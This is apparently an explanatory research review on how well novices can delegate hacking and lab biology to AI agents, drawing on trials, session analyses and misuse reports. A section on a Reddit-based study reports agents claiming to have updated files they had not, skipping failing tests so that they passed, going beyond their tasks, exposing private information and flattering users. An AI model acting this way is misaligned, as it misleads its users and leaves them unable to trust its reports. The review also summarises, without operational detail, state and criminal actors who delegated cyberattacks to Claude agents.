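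| Challenge | Solved with CAI? | Survey group who solved it | Hours: student / survey average | Attempts: student / survey average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CorpoFeed (beginner) | Yes | 16 of 18 | 7 / 1.8 | 19 / 4.4 |
| Cyber-Gateway (easy) | Yes | 7 of 7 | 1 / 0.8 | 5 / 1.7 |
| Nokia (easy) | Yes | 10 of 10 | 1 / 2.3 | 5 / 2.7 |
| KDF_Dream (medium) | No | 1 of 4 | 10 / 3.3 | 20 / 2.3 |
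| 60-seconds-to-flag (hard) | Yes | 2 of 4 | 4 / 7.7 | 10 / 5.0 |

She solved four of the five, including the one rated hardest. She made more attempts than the survey average on every challenge, but each attempt took less time. The agent let her try many strategies quickly, which may make up for missing knowledge on some tasks, as long as one of the strategies is right.

The comparison with the survey group is only rough. Respondents volunteered, and reported their times and attempt counts from memory. Only four had tried each of the two harder challenges. About a third had never used AI for hacking, but more than half had used it in some way, so this was not a group working without AI. Alias Robotics, which develops CAI, also gave the researchers early access and support.

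Schachner delegated only part of the work. When the agent's suggestions seemed generic or did not fit the challenge, she questioned them and either changed her instructions or investigated herself. On CorpoFeed, CAI could not use a debugging tool properly, so she had to do a calculation by hand. Her background in computer systems probably helped, and someone without it might have failed this beginner-level challenge. She relied on the agent more when she repeatedly got stuck, much as the lower-scoring players at William & Mary did.

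She mostly used Claude Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 3.7, and Haiku 3.5 solved at most 3 of the 17 challenges at William & Mary even with the best scaffold. She spent ten hours and 20 attempts on KDF_Dream without solving it, while the one expert in the survey who tried it reported solving it in an hour, on the first attempt. A newer model might have solved it.

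## What does a person who delegates still need to know?

Schachner could rely on her background in computer systems, but one student's results can't show which kinds of knowledge still matter when an agent does the work. In *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), Anthropic analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from roughly 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. More than half of the sessions consisted of writing, fixing or testing software.

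An AI model identified the important decisions in each transcript and attributed each one to the person or the agent. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counted as finished, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. In a typical session, the person sent about four messages, and the agent took around ten actions in response to each.

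### Knowing the subject matters more than knowing how to code

The model also rated each person's expertise on a five-point scale from novice to expert, based on how precisely they directed the agent, what they asked it to check, and whether they corrected the agent or it corrected them. The rating applies to the task, not the person's career. An accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if she can say exactly which rules a script must enforce and notices the case it gets wrong. A senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language counts as a beginner.

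Anthropic counted a session as a verified success if the model judged that the person had achieved their goal and the transcript contained firm evidence of it, such as passing tests, saved work or the person's own confirmation. It counted a session as hitting trouble if there was clear evidence of a problem, such as errors, repeated attempts or a frustrated user.

| Outcome | Rated novice | Rated intermediate or higher |
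| --- | --- | --- |
| Verified success, all sessions | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success, all sessions | 77% | 91–92% |
| Verified success after trouble | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| At least partial success after trouble | 60% | 80–81% |
| Abandoned after trouble | 19% | 5–7% |

Most of the gain came between novice and intermediate, and experts did only slightly better than intermediates. A person who delegates apparently needs a working grasp of the subject, but not mastery.

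Giving up early explains only part of the novices' poor results after trouble. About 40% of their troubled sessions failed completely, compared with about 20% for people rated intermediate or higher. "Abandoned" sessions, which failed without the agent writing any code, account for about 13 points of that gap. The other 7 points come from sessions that failed even though the agent had written code, so telling novices to persist would probably not be enough.

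Occupation mattered much less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time and everyone else 29%. The ten largest occupational groups were all within seven points of the software group, and managers scored slightly above it. Anthropic suggests managers may be good at directing an agent, or may just be more likely to say so when they get what they asked for.

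The lawyers and accountants in the data mostly lacked coding skills, which the agent supplied, but they could still judge whether a contract clause was missing or a total was wrong. Their results therefore don't show that anyone can use an agent to do anything. A novice in a biology or hacking study lacks knowledge of the subject itself, so the relevant figures are those for people rated novice.

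### How much can the ratings support?

A model rated both expertise and success from the same transcript, so the two ratings are not independent. Asking the agent to run the tests makes a user look more expert, and passing tests are also evidence of success. An equally successful novice who closes the window without saying anything leaves no such evidence. Among sessions that at least partly succeeded, about a fifth of novices' sessions (15 of 77) were verified successes, compared with about a third of other users'. This gap could mean that novices got worse results or that they left less evidence of good ones.

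A session's outcome could also affect the expertise rating. If the agent misunderstands a request and the session goes badly, the person's instructions may look vague in hindsight. Missing evidence is less likely to distort the gap in partial success, 77% against more than 90%, but hindsight could still distort it.

Anthropic compared sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value, month, subject and broad type of occupation. But people chose their own tasks, so experts may have taken on much harder ones than novices in the same group. That would make the true effect of expertise larger than the measured one. Anthropic also left out the sessions with no clear goal, about 7.7% of the total, which would hide some of the novices' failures if novices are more likely to start without knowing what they want.

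The analysis excludes automated use, in which nobody exchanges messages with the agent. Anthropic says this is a substantial share of activity, and it is the closest thing to delegating a whole task. A person who needs four messages to finish a job has not fully delegated it. Anthropic was also studying its own product. It validated the ratings mainly against automatic activity records and another model's judgement, because the sessions were often too long for people to label reliably.

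The data include no score for the model alone and no group using a chatbot, so they can't show how much of the agent's ability novices were able to use, or whether they would have done worse without it. They do suggest that novices who delegate still do worse than people who know the subject.

### What goes wrong after people delegate

Agents' mistakes are easier to study if we know what people wanted from them. For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), most of them at Microsoft, gathered 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, dated from January 2025 to June 2026. They read posts until they had 120 complaints from users whose agents had not carried out a task as expected. They then drew up categories and used GPT-5.1 to search larger samples for any they had missed, which gave them 23 categories in total.

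The researchers then had the model label the whole collection, and it reported 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts. When they compared its labels with their own on 95 posts, about 95% of the failures it reported were real, but it missed about a third of the failures present. It may have missed a larger share in the full collection, because most of the 95 were posts in which it had already found a failure.

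Mittal and colleagues group the categories by what the agent did wrong. They can also be sorted by which of the person's remaining jobs offers the best chance to prevent or catch the failure:

| The person's job | What the agent did | Reports | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Set the goal and its limits | Went beyond the task, acted without asking or asked too often, planned unneeded work, exposed private information | 1,317 | 19.9% |
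| Supervise the work | Ignored instructions, departed from the agreed plan, kept running without progress, wasted time or money | 3,281 | 49.5% |
| Accept the result | Reported work it hadn't done, sounded too certain, passed a check without doing the job, stopped early | 2,025 | 30.6% |

The boundaries between these categories are debatable. A person could prevent an agent from going beyond its task by setting clearer limits, or catch it by watching. If all such cases counted as supervision, its share would rise to about 65% and the goal's would fall to about 4%.

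The most common complaint, at 15.4% of reports, was that an agent carried on after it had stopped making progress. Mittal and colleagues found that complaints about agents ignoring instructions or plans fell from about 31% to 21% of reports over the 18 months, while complaints about wasted resources and poor stopping decisions grew. They suggest that people began giving agents longer tasks as agents got better at following instructions. If so, a supervisor now spends less effort repeating instructions and more judging whether a busy agent is making progress. That is hard for a novice to judge. At William & Mary, it took someone with reverse-engineering experience to see that an agent was wasting its budget.

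Failures are harder to notice when a person is deciding whether to accept an agent's work. One user found that an agent had reported updating 15 files when it had not updated one of them. Another asked an agent to make failing tests pass, and it marked the tests to be skipped. A person who reads only the agent's summary would accept both results.

The percentages are shares of complaints and don't measure how often agents fail. In a follow-up survey of 73 regular agent users, how often people had experienced a type of failure was almost uncorrelated with how often it appeared on Reddit (rank correlation 0.03). For example, flattery made up 1.3% of the Reddit reports, but 13 of the 16 people asked about it had experienced it.

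The study also excluded posts in which an agent couldn't do the task, because its subject was how agents carry out work. Its taxonomy therefore leaves out a large part of what can go wrong for a novice.

Survey participants expected more serious failures to be harder to notice (a correlation of −0.61 across the 23 categories). The ratings are opinions, and only 14 to 17 people rated each category, but the participants were well placed to judge, since almost half were software engineers and another third were researchers. People who had not experienced a failure but thought it plausible rated it as harder to notice than people who had experienced it, and novices have had fewer chances to learn what a failure looks like.

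Novices may also be mostly missing from the Reddit data. Mittal and colleagues define a failure as a departure from what the user expected, so a person with no idea how the work should go would have few failures to report. When one survey participant's agent changed more than it should have, the participant compared the files before and after, discarded the changes and made the intended fix by hand. Someone who could not have made the fix would have had to keep the agent's version or ask it to try again.

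### How much is a good goal worth?

One thing an agent needs from a person is where to look. In a web security study by Irregular and the security company Wiz, agents solved nine of ten challenges when researchers pointed them at one website at a time. When the researchers instead gave them the whole domain that hosted the challenges and asked them to find weaknesses anywhere in it, the agents solved fewer challenges, and each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as much.

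The weaknesses were the same in both tests, so the drop in performance came from having to choose where to work. The agents jumped between sites, tried superficial checks and often abandoned promising leads. A human tester narrowed the search when they found something interesting.

The extra cost would not stop anyone, since a success still cost between $1 and $10. The bigger obstacle is that the agents no longer solved some challenges, though Irregular doesn't say how many. Even the broad test had flags to confirm a success. Without flags, Irregular's agents tended to report weaknesses that didn't exist and exaggerate minor ones.

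A person can also make the agent's job harder by saying too much. While investigating how an attacker had got into a customer's system, Wiz gave an agent three locations that an earlier search had found. The agent worked on them for about an hour, took roughly 500 actions and found nothing. A human investigator assumed that the earlier search had missed something, searched more widely, and identified the cause in about five minutes.

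Irregular concludes that agents can trust their instructions too much. The case fits that conclusion, but the researchers didn't run the agent without the three locations. The investigator had also already watched it fail, which was a useful hint. If the conclusion is right, a novice who adds a confident but wrong guess to the prompt could do worse than one who only states the goal. An expert's guess would more often be right, and at William & Mary, players who added useful knowledge sometimes beat the autonomous agents.

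The tests used models from mid to late 2025, and Irregular says that later ones need less direction. Newer agents may be much better at choosing where to look within a network. But they can't choose the person's goal, and even a very capable agent has to guess if that goal is vague.

### Trust that carries over from other tasks

Before setting a goal, a person has to decide whether to give the task to an AI. Most people will base that decision partly on how well the AI did at something else. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) tested how such impressions carry over from one task to another. They had 240 US adults do three kinds of task in random order with what appeared to be the same AI assistant. They scripted its answers to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel planning and 90% on questions about pictures.

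Each person did ten items of each kind. For each item, they chose whether to answer it themselves or let the AI answer, without first seeing the AI's answer. Afterwards they saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that the AI would get the next item right.

People partly carried over their estimate of the AI's accuracy from one kind of task to the next. An estimate 10 points higher at the end of one task went with an estimate about 3 points higher at the start of the next, even though the AI's accuracy on the two tasks was unrelated.

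They also learned slowly. The researchers compared each change in a person's estimate with the change that Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, would require:

change = (outcome − current estimate) / (n + t)

The outcome is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, t is the number of answers seen so far, and n measures how firmly the person held their first opinion, as a number of imagined earlier answers. Suppose someone starts with an estimate of 50% and n = 9, then sees the AI make a mistake. Their estimate should fall by 0.5/10, or 5 percentage points. Participants changed their estimates by about half as much as the formula required, so a typical person would move 2.6 points.

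People who thought the AI was more accurate delegated more, while those who were more confident in themselves delegated less. With both factors considered together, a 10-point increase in belief in the AI's accuracy raised the odds of delegating by about 21%, and a 10-point increase in self-confidence lowered them by about 14%.

As a rough estimate from these figures, someone who ends one task believing the AI is right 90% of the time, instead of 50%, would start the next with an estimate about 12 points higher. That would raise the odds of delegating by about a quarter. This carry-over effect is moderate, and ten clear results on the new task would reduce it.

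The participants saw the correct answer after every item, but novices who delegate a whole task may get only an agent's plausible report, which provides far less feedback. Without clear feedback, an impression formed while drafting emails could last much longer. The participants also made choices about single answers from a scripted AI, with nothing to set up or supervise, so the experiment is better evidence about the decision to delegate than about how delegation goes.

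These effects don't necessarily push novices in the wrong direction. The trade-offs of checking favour delegation whenever the AI is much better than the person, and low self-confidence makes people delegate more. The danger is that a novice will refuse to use the AI for something it does well after seeing it fail at something easy, or will trust it with a task it can't do.

### Who has delegated real misuse?

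In *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic described a Chinese state-sponsored group's misuse of Claude, which it had detected in mid-September 2025. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) reports that the group broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. The group had built a scaffold that let Claude Code carry out many stages of the attack and make decisions along the way. It delegated extensively, but it was well resourced and Anthropic called it highly sophisticated.

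*Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, September 2026) covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One heading reads "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers", and Anthropic says that AI carried out or coordinated most of the hacking operations it describes. People still chose the targets and reviewed what the agents stole. The division of labour was roughly the same in the Claude Code sessions, where people kept most of the planning.

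The operators in the cases were a mixed group:

- A Russian-speaking espionage operation targeted more than 20 organisations. The person involved stepped in mainly to improve the instructions that drove the agents.
- Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for large data thefts, stole data for extortion. One took data belonging to about 200 customers of a software provider, in a campaign in which agents did nearly all of the work.
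- Several university students in Hunan, China, used Claude to build and coordinate attacks on governments and companies, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic 揭 7 大 Claude 濫用類別 由網絡攻擊到導彈研發* (2026), and obtained citizens' data from a government agency in Southeast Asia.
- A consultant in Mali, working alone with Claude as his engineering team, built a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards.

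None of these cases clearly involves a novice. The espionage operation and the extortionists had their own tools and infrastructure, and CyberScoop describes the students' operation as an "exploit foundry", which doesn't suggest beginners. The Indian Express' *Russian espionage, dissident monitoring and AI cyberattacks* concludes that someone with relatively limited expertise can probably now run operations that used to require a lot of it. But the published cases give much better support to the claim that one capable person can now do the work of a team, which doesn't necessarily mean that an agent gives a beginner an expert's judgement.

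Guru and colleagues provide broader evidence from the 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking. They gave each account a risk score based on the attacker's profile, how much the model contributed, and the actual or possible harm. Technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of the score and accounted for about 8% of its variation. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, and the researchers saw more low- and mid-skilled attackers using models during live operations instead of only in preparation.

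This is the best sign in Anthropic's data that less skilled people are delegating more dangerous work. But the score measures how worrying an account is, not whether its attacks succeeded. Anthropic also had to estimate skill from activity on its own platform, where a competent agent can make its operator look more skilled. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise.

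The published cases are even less representative, because Anthropic chose the most notable and novel ones.

Data theft may be an unusually easy crime to delegate because the thief can see whether the agent has brought back the data, just as a CTF player can see whether it has found the flag. But at least one suspected ShinyHunters affiliate still showed poor judgement in other matters, leaving server addresses and access credentials exposed.

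Weapons are harder to check. unwire.hk reports that a group in northern Yemen used Claude in place of software engineers on several missile and rocket projects. The group's test of a guided rocket appears to have failed, and Anthropic found no evidence that the group had produced a working weapon. A failed launch is obvious, but someone still has to work out whether the fault was in the software, the hardware or the assembly. Anthropic's report also includes five cases of possible biological misuse, but the people involved were working scientists, and the company could not establish that any of them meant harm.

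## Does delegation help when the work must be done by hand?

Hacking and programming take place on a computer, so an agent can carry out every step and see the result. In a biology laboratory, someone has to measure liquids, keep cells alive and notice when a sample looks wrong. An agent can tell a novice what to do, but unless the laboratory is automated, the novice still has to do it.

The best evidence on novices in a laboratory comes from a randomised trial by Active Site, a research non-profit. Participants used chatbots, so the trial can't show directly whether delegation helps. But their notebooks make it possible to separate some of the planning mistakes from the manual ones, and an agent could take over the planning.

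### Eight weeks at the bench

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half were in biological fields. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The AI group could use the leading models of mid-2025 from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests.

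Participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. Growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus were the core tasks, which together stand in for the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers stated the goal of each task but gave no instructions. Participants had to find a method themselves and pick the materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The scientists who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

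Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three core tasks, a difference that was not significant. The researchers had planned the trial assuming that 40.4% of the AI group and 18.8% of the internet group would finish. Because so few people in the internet group succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

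The researchers pooled all five tasks in a Bayesian model for more precision. They estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success on a typical task by about 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes a modest harm, no effect and a more than doubled success rate. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had registered in advance.

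### Where the AI helped

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the organisation's own summary, gives the success rates for each task:

| Task | Internet only | With AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Measuring small volumes | 78% | 82% |
| Growing cells | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was significant. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where the AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of the AI group and 62.5% of the internet group succeeded at this task, a significant difference. But the researchers tested several outcomes without adjusting for it, so this one significant result is only moderate evidence.

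Hong and colleagues also split four of the tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people reached each one. The AI group was ahead on 21 of the 22 (Active Site's summary counts 16 of 17), all but the last step of DNA assembly. The steps of a task aren't independent, so this is weaker evidence than the count suggests. If a few more people in the AI group start a task, the group will probably be ahead on the next several steps too.

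In the laboratory, the AI group made its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but the two groups were about equally likely to request the right ones. This resembles RAND's hacking trial, where AI mostly helped novices get started.

### More chatbot use did not predict success

Hong and colleagues found that heavier chatbot use did not predict novices' success at growing cells in the lab, whether they measured use by the amount of text exchanged with the models or by the number of images uploaded. They analyzed this task because too few people completed the later ones. In the biology study by Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, novices who deferred more to the AI reportedly did better.

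Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* (May 2026) reports that people who leaned on their chatbots did no better than those who used them sparingly, but the trial's results are too uncertain to establish that. The estimate for text was positive, with odds of success 1.39 times as high for heavier users. The interval ran from 0.71 to 2.73, so the results are consistent with heavier use having no effect or more than doubling the odds.

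People can also use a chatbot heavily without deferring to it. They ask more questions when they are stuck, so heavy use may be a sign of trouble, and someone who argues with every answer exchanges more text than someone who follows the first one. The trial didn't measure how often people followed the chatbot's advice.

Even so, deference probably helps less here. Accepting every answer helps when the AI is right more often than the person, as it was on most of the computer-based biology questions. In the trial, participants got usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but on DNA assembly the models often recommended the wrong materials. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". A novice who deferred more would have copied more of these mistakes.

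For growing cells, carrying out the instructions by hand may have been harder than getting them. Once a novice has a good procedure, talking more with the AI does little to improve their manual technique. Both groups named YouTube as the most useful resource, ahead of any single AI model, probably because a video shows what the work should look like. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group came to think less of the AI's help, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

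Luca Righetti, another senior author, offers a different explanation in a post for METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. The results of a trial like this depend on both the model's ability and how well participants use it, and many participants may be slow to learn how. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI, but 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, though a photograph might help a model work out what had gone wrong. Righetti cautions that nobody yet knows whether more images would have helped.

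### What the notebooks showed

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports that much of the novices' failure at DNA assembly happened before anyone did any manual work. SecureBio and RAND had reviewed the participants' chatbot conversations and notebooks to check whether the poor results came from a lack of manual skill, as they appeared to.

The task began with planning, which participants could do entirely on a computer. They had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set the researchers supplied, and a suitable way to join them. In the original analysis, 60 people in the AI group requested materials and 56 of them requested the right ones. Only 12 then produced the right result, so about four in five seemed to have failed at the bench.

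But many of the 56 had requested several pieces, and only some of those were right. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore looked at what each person had actually used in their last attempt:

| Stage | Original count | Count from the notebooks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Requested materials | 60 | 60 |
| Chose the right pieces | 56 | 33 |
| Also used a workable method | not counted | 29 |
| Produced the right result | 12 | 12 |
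| Success at the hands-on stage | 12/56 = 21% | 12/29 = 41% |

Only 29 people went to the bench with a plan that could have worked. Of these, 41% succeeded, about twice the rate based on the original count.

Most of the planning losses were failures to combine the right pieces into a working plan. Twenty-three people had the right pieces among the materials they requested but used a wrong combination, and another four used the right pieces with the wrong method. Only four people never requested the right pieces. However, some of the 23 may have requested several pieces because they didn't know which were right, in which case their failure was one of judgement.

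The novices weren't always to blame. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the mid-2025 models made several consequential mistakes. If a model alone would have made the same mistake, a novice who followed its advice did not underperform it. The counts don't show how many of the 31 unworkable plans came from wrong advice and how many from people misusing correct advice.

An agent could plausibly prevent both kinds of failure at this step. It could work directly from the files, without the novice choosing what to paste into a chat. Because the participants knew exactly what they had to produce, an agent could also compare the expected result of its plan with the target and try again if they differed. Being able to check its success makes the planning step more like a capture-the-flag exercise than like the rest of the laboratory work. The agent would also give the novice one complete plan, with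 pieces and a method that fit together.

Better models may make an agent less necessary. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make these mistakes and handle poorly written prompts much better. A novice with a 2026 chatbot would therefore probably start with a workable plan more often than the people in the trial did. They could still use the right pieces with the wrong method, or change a correct plan because it looked odd. The reanalysis tested the newer models' advice, but nobody has yet reported what novices do with it at the bench.

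### What could a perfect planner have changed?

If a perfect planning agent had given all 60 people a correct plan and 41% had carried it out successfully, the notebook counts suggest that roughly 25 would have completed the DNA assembly task, compared with 12 in the trial. That would be 32% of the whole AI group, compared with 16% in the trial and 18% in the internet group.

This is an upper-end illustration, and it could fail for several reasons:

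- The 29 people with workable plans may have been more careful or capable than the 31 without them. If the 31 had succeeded only half as often with a correct plan, the total would have been about 18.
- Rodriguez and colleagues used each person's last attempt. Someone who started with the right plan, failed at the bench and then switched to a wrong plan counts as a planning failure. Moving such people to the other column would lower the 41%.
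- The sample is small. With 12 successes out of 29, the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 25% to 59%, which gives between 15 and 36 successes among the 60.
- A novice may not follow a correct plan.

The number could be higher for two reasons. Seventeen people in the AI group never requested any materials, and an agent might have got some of them started. People who began with a correct plan would also have had more time to repeat the manual steps, and the practice might have raised their success rate.

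The effect on the trial's main result would have been smaller. About 14 of the 77 people in the AI group (18%) produced the harmless virus, a task they could try only after successfully growing cells. These 14 had therefore completed two of the three core tasks, but only four of them also completed DNA assembly. If 41% of the other ten had done so with a perfect plan, about eight people (10% of the group) would have completed all three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group. That gap could still easily be due to chance. Some of the ten may already have had a workable plan and failed at the bench, in which case the agent would have added even less.

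Even if all ten had assembled the DNA, the completion rate would have been at most 18%, because 63 people in the AI group had not produced the virus. The reanalysis doesn't show how much of that failure came from planning, but some must have come from the manual work.

### The novice becomes the agent's hands

When a novice delegates a hacking task, the agent does the work and the novice sets the goal and accepts the result. In a laboratory, the agent does the planning, but the novice still has to carry out its instructions by hand, and has never practised that work.

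A model without a robot can't grow cells, so it scores zero by itself on a task that requires growing them, and novices can't score below that. They can underperform the model only on steps it can complete by itself, such as choosing the pieces of DNA. A high score on those steps is weak evidence of how many people will finish the full task.

Errors add up over the manual steps of a procedure, as they do over an agent's steps, so a novice can fail even with a perfect plan. The agent could still help after planning by catching a mistake early enough for the novice to repeat the step, but only if it could find out what had happened.

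Delegating work done by hand is harder than delegating work done on a computer. In the first PentestGPT experiments, testers ran the model's commands and gave it the exact output. A novice at the bench has to describe a cloudy liquid or take a usable photograph, and may not know which details matter. Members of the public in the medical trial similarly often left out symptoms that the chatbot needed. An agent can ask for missing details, but it can't detect that the novice skipped a step unless somebody tells it.

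Manual work is also harder to repeat. An agent can rerun a program within seconds, while a failed attempt at the bench can take days and use up materials. The 83% chance of at least one success in the earlier example assumed five attempts, so it doesn't apply to someone who has time for only two.

Hong and colleagues did not test agent scaffolds, and they warn against using their results to predict the effects of such tools or of systems that automate laboratory work. If the laboratory work were automated, the agent would carry out its own plan, as in ordinary delegation.

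### How good are agents at the planning?

The perfect planner is hypothetical, and tests of real models suggest that they are still some way from it. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report, tested seven leading models as agents, without novices, on whether they could choose and operate specialised biological software.

Many of the models scored at or near 80% on questions about which program suits a given job. All seven models did worse when the question described a realistic project and they had to work out what kind of program it needed. Refusals don't explain the whole drop, because models that answered nearly every question also did worse. The agents could often operate two programs themselves, but most could not do so with perfect consistency. Many failures came from mishandling data or trouble working autonomously.

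Lee and colleagues also varied how much biological detail the prompts contained, to imitate users with different levels of knowledge. More detail did not reliably improve the results. This could mean that novices who delegate lose little by knowing less, but Lee and colleagues point out that, on one of the tasks, the extra detail did not address the agents' mistakes. Someone who understood the software might have written a more useful prompt than someone who only understood the biology.

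The agents also refused many requests, particularly the riskier ones. Participants in Active Site's trial used models without safety classifiers, so in this respect the trial was easier for novices than ordinary access would be.

Benchling, a laboratory software company, ran a test closer to hands-on lab work. *Can LLMs work in the wet lab?* describes how the company collected changes that scientists had made to published procedures to make them work, and turned these changes into tasks for models. Anthropic's Opus 5 scored 59.2%, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 47.1% and the open-weight Kimi K3 scored 45.7%.

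The figure of 25 successes depends heavily on nearly perfect plans. If only 59% of the 60 people had received a workable plan, and 41% of those had carried it out, roughly 15 would have succeeded, only three more than in the trial. That estimate is probably too pessimistic for DNA assembly, because Benchling's tasks are different and 2026 models apparently no longer make the planning mistakes that hurt participants most.

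Plans that experts write with AI help aren't reliable either. Hindustan Times reports that in an Anthropic test, people with doctoral-level expertise worked faster and wrote better plans for complex virology experiments with the company's models than with the internet alone, but every plan still contained critical errors that would have made the experiment fail. The experiments were harder than those in Active Site's trial, and the experts could not test and correct their plans.

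A planner that learns from failed attempts would also need to interpret raw results. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) introduces a benchmark of 100 routine tasks to test this. OpenAI notes that everyday lab work involves ambiguous images and conflicting observations, which benchmarks built from the tidy figures in scientific papers may miss.

### Is hands-on skill a lasting barrier?

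If agents become good planners, the main question is how long a novice needs to learn the hands-on work. Much of that work depends on what researchers call tacit knowledge, the skill and judgement that people gain through experience and find hard to write down.

Michael Imperiale, an emeritus professor of microbiology at the University of Michigan, told Hindustan Times that producing a virus "is not as simple as introducing a DNA or RNA molecule into cells". The article lists working out why an experiment failed and fixing the problem in the next one among the skills a textbook can't teach. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a professor at George Mason University who has interviewed people from cold war weapons programmes, argues that anyone who needs a model's help won't know when its advice is bad. Torres thinks the trial should reduce concern about people without a scientific background.

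SecureBio disagrees about the importance of inexperience. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the term lumps together skills that differ greatly in difficulty. They give rough learning times, drawing on about 60 years of laboratory experience among SecureBio's scientists:

| Skill | Time to learn |
| --- | --- |
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
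| Following a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adjusting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing unfamiliar failures | Years |

Jia and colleagues accept that expert judgement is a barrier for novices, but argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic skills, which many people acquire. They point out that US institutions awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and that about 7,500 students a year take part in iGEM, a competition in engineering biological systems. They add that training materials are easy to find and that many procedures tolerate some mistakes.

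The two sides therefore agree on more than the word "myth" suggests. The Hindustan Times article treats working out why an experiment failed as essential. SecureBio's table puts that skill at the bottom when the failure is unfamiliar, with a learning time of years. The two sides disagree about whether an attacker would need it. That question is about particular weapons, so a trial with harmless materials can't answer it.

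The evidence on learning times is mixed. Students with degrees had teachers and years of practice, so their learning times are weak evidence about a novice working alone. Active Site's trial is a better guide, and it partly supports SecureBio. More than half of the internet group grew cells without any instruction, although the researchers had expected this to be difficult because it relies on tacit knowledge. But after eight weeks, only 12 to 18% of participants had produced the harmless virus. The reanalysis weakens the case that manual skill is a barrier in DNA assembly, where up to 41% of the people with a workable plan succeeded.

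These results don't show what an attacker with more time could do. Participants had 156 hours, while a determined person might spend a year. But participants had a fully equipped laboratory and ready supplies, which an attacker would have to obtain, and Hong and colleagues never asked them to combine the tasks into one continuous process.

An agent could help with several rows of SecureBio's table by supplying the procedure, reminding the novice of the timing and suggesting likely causes of a common failure. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's objection still applies to advice that the agent can't check by computer, because a novice who gets a bad result won't know whether the plan or their own technique was at fault. If a correct plan works 41% of the time in a novice's hands, it will fail twice in a row 35% of the time (0.59^2), so abandoning a plan after two failures would often be a mistake. Several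 of the people who used the wrong pieces in their last attempt may have abandoned a correct plan earlier in the trial, though we can't tell from the counts.

Torres told Hindustan Times that newer models seemed less likely to invent plausible but wrong answers than those his team had tested. Active Site had scheduled a follow-up trial for later in 2026.

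## How can the effects of the agent, the model and the novice be told apart?

To separate the effects of the model, the scaffold and the operator, researchers have to change one and keep the other two the same. They have done this many times for models and scaffolds, but hardly ever for operators. If a follow-up to the laboratory trial gave novices both newer models and agents, and more of them succeeded, nobody could tell which change had helped. RAND's hacking studies already have this problem, because the model, the scaffold and the operator all changed between the trial by Aguirre and colleagues and the agent test by Sperisen and colleagues.

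### One model in three scaffolds

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2026), Lin, Jones and colleagues had ten security professionals and several agents look for weaknesses in the same university network of about 8,000 machines. They compared the first ten hours of each agent's work with about ten hours from each person. They scored each confirmed weakness on how hard it was to find and exploit and how serious it was, then added up the points.

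They also built their own scaffold, ARTEMIS, in which one model acts as a supervisor, keeps a to-do list, and hands tasks to copies of an agent that work in parallel.

| Entrant | Model | Reports | Valid | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best professional | none | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS, mixed | Claude Sonnet 4, with five models taking turns as supervisor | 11 | 82% | 95.2 |
| ARTEMIS, single | GPT-5 | 11 | 55% | 53.2 |
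| Codex | GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 |
| Weakest professional | none | 3 | 100% | 25.4 |
| CyAgent | Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 57% | 23.6 |
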